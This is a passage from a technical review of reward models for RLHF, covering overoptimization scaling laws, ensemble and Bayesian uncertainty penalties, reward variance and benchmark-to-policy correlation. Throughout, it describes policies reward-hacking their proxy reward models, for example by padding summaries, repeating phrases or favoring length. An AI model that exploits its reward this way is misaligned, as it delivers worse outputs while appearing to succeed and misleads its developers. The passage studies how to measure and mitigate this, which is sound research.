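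The correlation formula gives a rough estimate of how weakly correlated the thirteen models' errors must be to match an 8B model. On RM-Bench, Skywork's 0.6B model has an accuracy of 74.4% and its 8B model 82.6%. If errors in the margin follow a normal distribution and all pairs are equally difficult, about two independent 0.6B models would match the 8B model. Thirteen models do as well as two independent ones only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.45. This means that when one model ranks a pair wrongly, any other model should make the same mistake less than about 46% of the time. A developer can check this with two fine-tuned models before training the rest.

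If accuracy matters most, one larger backbone with an uncertainty estimate that takes little compute is therefore usually the better choice. Separate full models may add little to that estimate when they share a backbone. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on one 1.3B backbone were about as good for training a policy as three complete reward models. If detecting unfamiliar prompts matters more, a few small models from different families, such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma, should be more diverse than many copies of one model. The developer would need to fit a separate temperature for each model before comparing their margins.

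Whichever design they choose, developers can use labelled pairs to test whether u adds any information to the preference probability. For example, they can take all pairs with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 and use u to split them into a more uncertain and a less uncertain half. If accuracy is the same in both halves, u provides no extra information about errors at that level of confidence. With 200 pairs in each half, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so only a fairly large effect would be detectable.

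## How far a policy can be optimized against a small reward model

Tests of accuracy, calibration and uncertainty use a fixed set of responses, but the responses change when a developer trains a policy against the reward model. The policy learns to give answers that earn a high reward, including ones the reward model overrates, so the reward can keep rising while the answers get worse. A larger reward model and more preference data both allow more optimization before this happens, though the benefit of extra data shrinks quickly. Improving the reward model's benchmark score often makes no difference to the trained policy.

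### Gold and proxy reward models

Researchers must judge the policy's answers many times during training to observe overoptimization, which would be expensive with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6B-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the policy's answers with both that proxy and the gold model.

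In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked candidate answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 candidates it chose an answer about tornadoes, which had a proxy reward of 0.90 but a gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000 candidates it chose an answer with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts are much smoother.

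The gold model has errors of its own, and this set-up can't reveal a policy that exploits them.

### The laws from 2022

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which are older than any backbone a developer would choose today. Their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and their main policy had 1.2 billion. They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two formulas fitted the average gold reward R:

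best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is zero for the starting policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. Each method has its own fitted α and β, and this β is not the KL coefficient from the training objective.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence depends only on N. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that a given response beats. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) over the chosen responses. Since the average of log u for the best of N is −1/N, this gives

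KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The divergence is 1.8 for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully at N = 60,000.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of R is zero.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of R | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
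| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N. The gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. It is 0.99 at N = 16, 1.25 at the peak and 1.16 at N = 60,000. If β were 0.15, the peak would be 1.67, at about 180,000 candidates. The reinforcement-learning peak is also sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.1 and raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

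#### What a larger proxy changes

In both laws, β fell as the proxy grew, so policies could be optimized further against larger proxies and reached a higher gold reward. For best-of-N, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and let only β vary.

Gao and colleagues explain the constants α and β by two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's rewards. If the noise has the same variance as the true reward and both follow normal distributions, selecting for a high proxy reward raises the true reward by only half as much as the proxy reward. This lowers α, but the true reward still rises. The second kind of error appears on responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, a proxy may keep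 rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β, and so most of the eventual decline in true reward, to this second kind of error. On that reading, a larger backbone helps mainly by scoring unfamiliar responses more accurately.

Size did not make up for a lack of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Averaged over sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

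#### What a larger policy changes

Policy size mattered less. A 6B policy started better than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The result is different when the policy is its own reward model, as in DPO. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a 2024 study of such methods in which a 6.9B model overoptimized less than a 1B model. In these methods, a larger policy also means a larger implied reward model, so this finding doesn't conflict with the earlier one.

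A developer shouldn't use the same KL limit for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning used much more KL for the same improvement. In these experiments, adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

### How preference data limits the gain

The 2022 laws have no explicit term for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they found that the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

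√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits how far the policy can be optimized. If K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use everything the reward model has learned. If log M is small, there is no reliable information to guide further optimization.

#### Why the formula has this shape

The proof assumes that the responses' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then derives two upper limits on the gain.

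The first limit comes from the KL budget. With a budget of K, a policy that starts with no information about the rewards can raise its average reward by at most σ√(2K). Best-of-N sampling gives the intuition. Its KL divergence is close to log N for large N, and the best of N normal draws with standard deviation σ is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. Even with an unlimited KL budget, the policy can do no better than choose the best compared response that suits the prompt. If a share p of all responses suits a typical prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

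Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can get close to these limits. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks all the responses. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so for large M the achievable gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

This theoretical model leaves out most of what a backbone contributes. A real reward model can apply what it learns from comparing two poems to a third, whereas the proof treats each response's reward as independent of all others. The share p only crudely represents that kind of generalization.

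In the theory, the ideal proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the data. As a policy is optimized harder against this proxy, the expected true reward levels off but never falls. A decline like the one in the 2022 experiments therefore indicates that the trained proxy differs from the ideal one.

#### What ten times more data buys

Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6. If K is large enough not to matter and we ignore p, the gain grows by a factor of √(12.6/10.3) = 1.106, or about 11%. Doubling the gain reached at 300,000 comparisons would require quadrupling log M, which means 300,000⁴, or about 8 × 10²¹, comparisons.

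The percentage depends on p. If only 1% of responses suit a given prompt, the relevant numbers are log 300 and log 3,000, and the same increase in data adds 18%.

In either case, ten times more data adds log 10, or 2.3, to the useful KL budget. For best-of-N, this means about ten times as many candidates. A developer who found that the gold reward peaked at 50 candidates could expect it to peak near 500 after collecting ten times as much data, if the theory holds for that reward model.

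#### What the experiments found at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with Qwen3 proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B and a 70B gold reward model based on Llama 3.3. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users and labelled 300 pairs of responses for each. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they then chose among N responses, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward over all values of N.

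The curve a + b√(log M) fitted the peak gold reward well at all three sizes. With noise-free labels and best-of-N, R² was 0.992 for 0.6B, 0.989 for 1.7B and 0.972 for 4B. A curve in √M fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.803 at 0.6B and 0.721 at 4B. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted the responses by e^(reward/λ), which imitates the ideal policy from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

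The experiment identified the curve more clearly with larger models. At 0.6B, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. At 1.7B and 4B with noise-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. This matters for planning because, with ten times more data, a gain proportional to log M would grow by 22%, rather than the 11% implied by the square root.

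The results table reports how well the curve fits at each size. This supports using the same kind of curve for all three backbones, but it doesn't show how much more a policy gains from a 4B proxy than from a 0.6B one. The 2022 experiments are more direct evidence on that question.

Each prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the larger training sets also contained more prompts. The benefit of extra data could come partly from the variety of prompts, in which case labelling more pairs for the same prompts would help less. The researchers also selected from existing responses without training a policy, so the formula still needs testing with reinforcement learning.

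### Scaling laws for generative judges

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used a language model that writes a verdict as the proxy. Their task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

The gold judge, a 32B Qwen3 model, was trained on pairs of Reddit stories with readers' votes as labels, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled stories to train proxy judges of 0.6B to 14B. Some proxies gave only an answer and were trained by imitation, while others reasoned before answering and were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict.

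The policies, which ranged from 0.6B to 8B parameters, were trained with a form of DPO that uses fresh responses. At each step, the policy generated two stories for a prompt, the proxy compared them in both orders, and the policy was trained on the pair unless the two judgments canceled out.

#### What the Elo ratings measure

Raychev and colleagues saved stories from each policy every 10 training steps and had the 32B gold judge compare stories from different policies and stages of training. They converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means the gold judge picks the higher-rated policy's stories 64% of the time.

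The ratings do not directly measure how much people like the stories. In one setting with a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so its ratings do not account for repetition across the whole set.

#### Gains per doubling

The researchers summarized each training run by its five highest ratings, then fitted those ratings with a linear function of the logarithms of policy size and judge size. The table shows the average rating gain per doubling in size and the win rate that gain implies.

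| Type of judge | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 176 points (73%) | 136 points (69%) |
| With reasoning | 119 points (66%) | 116 points (66%) |

Using a larger judge helps nearly as much as using a larger policy, and judges larger than the policy still helped. The fit is close (R² = 0.952), but it has six coefficients for 16 combinations of size and judge type, and its typical error is 51 points.

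The individual results are less regular than the averages. These are the ratings for a 4B policy.

| Judge size | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,467 | about 1,326 |
| 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |

Increasing the size of answer-only judges from 4B to 14B added 163 points, or about 90 per doubling. The fitted average, which also covers the smaller judges, is 136 per doubling, so the gain from each doubling probably shrinks as judges get larger here too.

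The policy trained with the 8B reasoning judge scored 51 points higher than the one trained with the 14B judge, which implies that the gold judge would prefer the 8B-trained policy's stories about 57% of the time. The difference is no larger than the typical error of the fit, and each result comes from one training run, so it is weak evidence that 8B is the better size. It does show that a larger reasoning judge isn't certain to produce a better policy.

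#### Overoptimization in the same experiments

A policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge followed the pattern Gao and colleagues described. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the proxy judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only the direction of each change matters.

Larger policies peaked sooner when trained against 4B reasoning judges. The 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found almost no effect of policy size, but they measured progress by KL divergence rather than training steps. A larger policy may just reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

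### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in best-of-N sampling. Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on RewardBench 2, then used each to choose among 16 responses on seven tests of math, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between the benchmark score and the average result was 0.87. The benchmark's Factuality category was the best single predictor.

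The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models, all with 8B parameters, to train the fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Before PPO, this policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by their backbone and by whether their preference data matched the prompts used in PPO. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so their scores can't be compared.

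| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 on Tulu, matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| 3 poor ones on Tulu, matching prompts | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| 2 on Tulu, other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| 3 on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but among the nine reasonable and well-matched reward models, the score made almost no difference to the policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a slightly worse policy.

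#### The effect of matching the policy's lineage

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-N, but improved the PPO policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the nine well-matched Tulu models.

Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and use the same tokenizer, but their later training differed. Choosing a reward model from the policy's broad family was therefore not enough in this experiment. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a backbone from the policy's own lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

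That recommendation can be hard to follow with a small reward model, because an 8B policy often has no smaller relative with the same later training. A developer may then have to choose between a matched 8B backbone and a smaller, mismatched one. Malik and colleagues didn't vary the reward model's size in the PPO runs, so their results can't show which is better.

The flat scores also don't prove that a small reward model is as good as a large one. Skywork's Qwen3 0.6B model scores 61.3 on RewardBench 2, which is within the flat range, but it has a different lineage from Tulu. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run. This hides any later decline, and the 2022 experiments found that larger proxies had an advantage during that decline.

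#### Other evidence against choosing by accuracy alone

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies when used for training.

Raychev and colleagues found a similar reversal with generative judges. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on fixed pairs of stories, but answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 126 points at the peak. The exception was the smallest policy. Among successive versions of one 4B reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

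The gold judge in that study was also an answer-only model, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. A different, much larger language model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred the answer-only policies in 42, close to an even split. The study therefore gives better evidence that higher accuracy did not help than that reasoning did harm.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses would be a more relevant measure. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's recipe for training reasoning models, reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or made it collapse. The team therefore used only prompts from the reward model's own preference data, and left out math and competitive programming. This agrees with the weaker PPO results that Malik and colleagues found for reward models trained on different prompts from the policy's.

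### Reward variance: why a less accurate model can teach faster

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of this result by reward variance, which accuracy does not measure. Reward variance is the variance of the rewards that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. It is low when the reward model gives nearly the same reward to every response the policy is likely to write.

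Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when its reward is above the average for that prompt. If all the sampled responses have almost equal rewards, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. This limit is proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance is eight times smaller. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy reward.

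Suppose a policy writes one good and one bad answer to each prompt, with equal probability. Reward model A scores the good answer 0.52 and the bad one 0.48 on every prompt, so it is 100% accurate. Reward model B scores one answer 0.80 and the other 0.20, but it scores the bad answer higher on a quarter of the prompts, so it is 75% accurate. At the start of training, the policy improves in proportion to the average amount by which good answers outscore bad ones. This is 0.04 for A and 0.30 for B, whose gap is 0.60 in the right direction on three quarters of the prompts and 0.60 in the wrong direction on the rest. The policy therefore improves more than seven times as fast with B at first. With enough training and no KL penalty, though, A would lead to good answers on every prompt, while B would make the policy worse on a quarter of them.

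Multiplying A's rewards could speed up training, with the same effect as lowering the KL coefficient and taking larger steps. Razin and colleagues normalized all their reward models before comparing variances to exclude such differences in scale. After normalization, a low variance usually means that most of the model's reward range reflects other distinctions, such as the difference between sensible answers and gibberish that the policy never writes. GRPO rescales the rewards for each prompt, so uniform compression like A's should matter less with GRPO.

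#### The experiment

Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8B Pythia policy with six reward models. Five learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. The sixth was the gold reward with the differences between its scores compressed, which lowered its variance without changing how it ranked responses. They also trained a policy directly on the gold reward.

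| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models produced a higher gold reward than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on imperfect models leveled off sooner and could fall.

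Across the six reward models, the increase in gold reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because of the experiment's design, in which the compressed model had perfect accuracy but very low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

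High variance does not make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment with four public reward models, a 2B model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy tested. Its own reward rose the most, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the model's rankings were poor. The best of the four reward models also differed between policies.

This theory fits the contrast that Malik and colleagues found. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the reward model scores the policy's own responses. A reward model with a different lineage from the policy might score them closer together, which would help explain its poor results in PPO. Confirming this would require measuring reward variance in those runs.

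Before training, developers can sample about ten responses per prompt from the policy, score them with each normalized reward model, and compare the average variances of the scores. They can then label some pairs of these responses to measure each reward model's accuracy on the text it will judge.

### Reward model sizes in current practice

*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open training recipe, uses Skywork's Qwen3 8B reward model. It puts training against this reward model last, so that the policy spends less time under a reward it could exploit. It also reduces positive rewards for overlong responses. The released policy comes from iteration 29.

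*Nemotron-Cascade* used a 72B reward model to train much smaller policies, of 8B and 14B, without a KL penalty. The paper compared Qwen2.5 reward models from 7B to 72B. RewardBench scores rose only from 92.0 to 95.2 with size, but the smaller reward models were more influenced by style. Policies trained with them lost more of their score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard when the evaluation corrected for style. The successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a 235B generative judge.

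Even with the 72B reward model, the policies lost 12 to 21 points of accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while their Arena-Hard scores rose by 18 to 20 points. The developers attribute the loss partly to a conflict between the answers people tend to prefer and the test's strict rules. They recovered most of the lost accuracy in a later stage, using a program that checks whether a response follows the instructions.

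## Using uncertainty when training a policy and choosing what to label

During training, a policy drifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. If the uncertainty estimate u is larger on those responses, a developer can use it to lower their reward or give them less weight in each update. It can also help a developer choose which responses annotators should compare next. In several experiments, though, most of the benefit came from averaging several reward models, which doesn't require u.

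### Penalizing uncertain responses

The simplest rule replaces the reward r with r − λu, where λ sets the penalty's strength and is separate from the KL coefficient β. Suppose best-of-3 sampling produces these responses.

| Response | r | u | Score with λ = 1 | Score with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Second | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Third | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

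Without a penalty, the rule picks the first response. With λ = 1, it picks the second, because that response's reward is only slightly lower and much more certain. The choice changes to the second response at λ = 0.43 and to the third at λ = 2. With a very large λ, the rule picks the response with the lowest u, regardless of reward.

An uncertainty estimate on the wrong scale has the same effect as a badly chosen λ. If u is three times too small, λ = 1 works like λ = 0.33, and the first response again scores highest. If u is ten times too large, the third scores highest. Some researchers subtract λu² instead of λu, which squares the error in scale. In *RewardUQ*, for example, the shortcut in the Bayesian head makes u at most half its proper size where training data is plentiful, so a variance penalty there would be at most a quarter of its proper size.

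Only differences in u between responses to the same prompt matter. If a prompt about Icelandic tax law raises u by 0.5 for every response, the penalty lowers all their scores equally and changes neither which response best-of-N picks nor the ideal policy.

Worst-case scoring uses the lowest reward from any ensemble member. It has no λ to choose, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If members' rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.87 below. Like the other rules for ensembles, it requires centred rewards, because otherwise the free constant in one member's rewards can decide the result.

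### How strong the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for λ from the KL coefficient. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution of plausible rewards for a response with a worse one, but pays a KL penalty for doing so. If that penalty also has strength β, the lowest value the adversary can reach is

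−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the average over plausible rewards. If those rewards follow a normal distribution, this equals the mean reward minus u²/(2β), which is a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). A very large β gives the plain mean, and a β close to zero gives worst-case scoring.

Suppose five reward heads score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. The mean reward is 1.6 and the sample variance is 0.8.

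| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −2.40 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a score far below the lowest head's reward of 0, which no weighting of the five heads could produce. KL coefficients are often this small or smaller, so the formula can penalize variance far too heavily. One successful experiment with β = 0.01 used λ = 0.5, whereas the formula would give 50. Hahami and colleagues, whose paper is purely theoretical, set the adversary's coefficient equal to the policy's for simplicity but acknowledge that the two can differ.

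The same paper also averages over plausible rewards without an adversary, and derives a rule in which uncertainty raises the reward instead of lowering it. The case for a penalty therefore assumes that errors tend to work against the developer. That is reasonable when a policy is searching for high rewards, because it will find overrated responses more often than underrated ones.

A small ensemble also estimates variance poorly. With normally distributed rewards, the variance estimate has a relative standard error of 71% with five members and 32% with 20. A practical alternative to the formula is to collect human labels on some of the policy's responses, try a few values of λ in best-of-N, and keep the value that selects the best responses.

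### Early tests with small ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining an ensemble's rewards: the mean, the lowest, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Their reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and their policy had 1.4 billion. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The five members of each ensemble shared a pretrained model and a training set, and differed only in the initial weights of their heads and the order of the data.

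With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, ensembles of 44M-parameter models improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward eventually declined when the ensemble used the mean rule, but not when it used either of the other two rules.

These percentages make the improvement look larger than it was for individual prompts. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the 44M ensemble's choice above a single model's choice only about 58% of the time, whichever rule the ensemble used. The table gives this win rate for the smallest and largest reward models, also with noisy labels and with λ = 0.5.

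| Reward model size | Best-of-N: mean | Best-of-N: with penalty | PPO: mean | PPO: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The mean rule ignores disagreement, so the difference between the two rules measures what the uncertainty estimate adds. This difference is 1.5 to 3.6 points in best-of-N and 7 to 8 points in PPO. With 44M members and noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean rule but only about 20% with a penalty, so the penalty kept the policy away from responses on which the members disagreed.

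The penalty and worst-case scoring reduced overoptimization in PPO, and adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement.

This experiment reversed labels at random. Real annotators may share a bias, for instance towards longer answers, and every member of an ensemble would learn it.

### Results with human preferences

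Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found much less benefit from the penalty. They trained policies with reinforcement learning at several KL coefficients, then scored their responses with a larger reward model. The table gives the highest average score at any coefficient on their helpfulness task. The penalty here is one standard deviation.

| Reward model | 220M | 770M | 3B |
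|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.83 | 2.32 |
| Five, same pretraining, mean | 1.50 | 2.20 | 2.56 |
| Five, same pretraining, with penalty | 1.59 | 2.19 | 2.48 |
| Five, different pretraining, mean | 1.75 | 2.29 | 2.65 |
| Five, different pretraining, with penalty | 1.70 | 2.29 | 2.69 |

Averaging helps at every size, but the penalty raises or lowers the result by less than 0.1. In best-of-N, worst-case scoring usually did slightly worse than the mean. For example, with differently pretrained 3B models, its win rate on summaries was 88.3%, compared with 90.0% for the mean.

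A single model of the next size up does about as well as an ensemble of five smaller models, with fewer parameters in total. A single 770M model scores 1.83, against at most 1.75 for five 220M models. A single 3B model scores 2.32, between the 2.29 from averaging the rewards of five differently pretrained 770M models and the 2.38 from taking their median. The larger model that scored the responses was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors.

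The ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Policies trained to write better summaries made them twice as long and copied passages about twice as long from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, probably because a summary with fewer details contains fewer possible errors. Every member rewarded these changes, so penalizing disagreement could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles show uncertainty about borderline cases but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate the same way.

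### Bayesian low-rank adapters

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated uncertainty from one reward model instead of an ensemble. They trained a low-rank adapter on a 70M backbone in the usual way. They then approximated the plausible values of the adapter's weights by a normal distribution around the trained weights. The variance of a response's reward is

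u² = gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance of the weights and g measures how much the reward changes when each weight changes slightly. This resembles the Bayesian linear head, but includes uncertainty about weights throughout the network.

The experiment used a 1.4B policy and a 7B gold reward model. In an extreme example of overoptimization, a response about companies that give back to the community degenerates into repeated phrases about ensuring "quality and quality". Its proxy reward is 7.1, but its gold reward is −0.9.

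In best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold reward under the ordinary reward model eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of u or u² from the reward gave considerably better results, and u² perhaps did slightly better at low KL divergence. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than the single model, and adding the Bayesian penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues also report the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, though developers rarely train without one.

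Their formula for ensembles treats the members' errors as independent, so five equally uncertain members give one fifth of the variance of a single member. Members built on the same backbone share many errors, so the formula makes the ensemble look more certain than it is. It also leaves out disagreement between the members' rewards, which a developer could add as a second source of variance.

### Reducing the weight of uncertain rewards

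GRPO, which rescales the rewards for each prompt, can amplify an unreliable reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A useful response gets a reward of 8, a long and repetitive one gets 20, and the average of all four is 9. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 6.6. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly the policy learns from it. The useful response has an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one +1.66, so the policy learns to write more like the repetitive response.

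Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict quantiles of the human rating for a response, and uses the median as the reward. It then combines neighbouring quantiles into an interval and chooses the interval's size on held-out data so that it contains the true rating 90% of the time. A wider interval means a noisier reward. If response i has noise variance n_i, UARM replaces its advantage with

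s² / (s² + n_i) · (r_i − average) / s

where s² is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise variance.

Suppose the repetitive response has a noise variance of 36 and the other three have 1 each. The average noise variance is 9.75, so s² falls from 44 to about 34. The repetitive response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.92, as intended. But the useful response still has a negative advantage, −0.17, because the average reward of 9 still includes the inflated reward of 20. A weighted average that gives uncertain rewards less influence would address this problem. If the repetitive response's noise variance were above about 173, s² would fall to almost zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the four responses.

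The scale of UARM's noise estimate is also questionable. UARM divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645 to get a standard deviation. For a normal distribution, that interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the median, so the calculation gives twice the true standard deviation and four times the true noise variance.

Pan and colleagues tested the reward model with an 8B backbone on three datasets. They kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured how well the predicted ratings matched the true ones. The table gives R², where 1 is a perfect match.

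| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Selecting by uncertainty clearly helps, but UARM's lead over the best alternative is small. The reported experiments don't train a policy, although the abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking. The researchers leave tests in reinforcement learning to future work. The interval's 90% guarantee assumes that new responses resemble the held-out data, which stops being true as the policy changes. The quantiles mainly describe how much ratings vary for familiar kinds of response, so the interval may not widen on unfamiliar ones.

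### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A developer can also replace an uncertain reward with a stronger model's judgment. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8B reward model that reads two responses together and predicts the margin between their rewards. Predicting the margin avoids the arbitrary constant that can be added to all of a prompt's rewards. The uncertainty u is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and rises as similarity falls. When u exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, compares the pair instead.

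As a control that many studies lack, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge and compared the accuracy.

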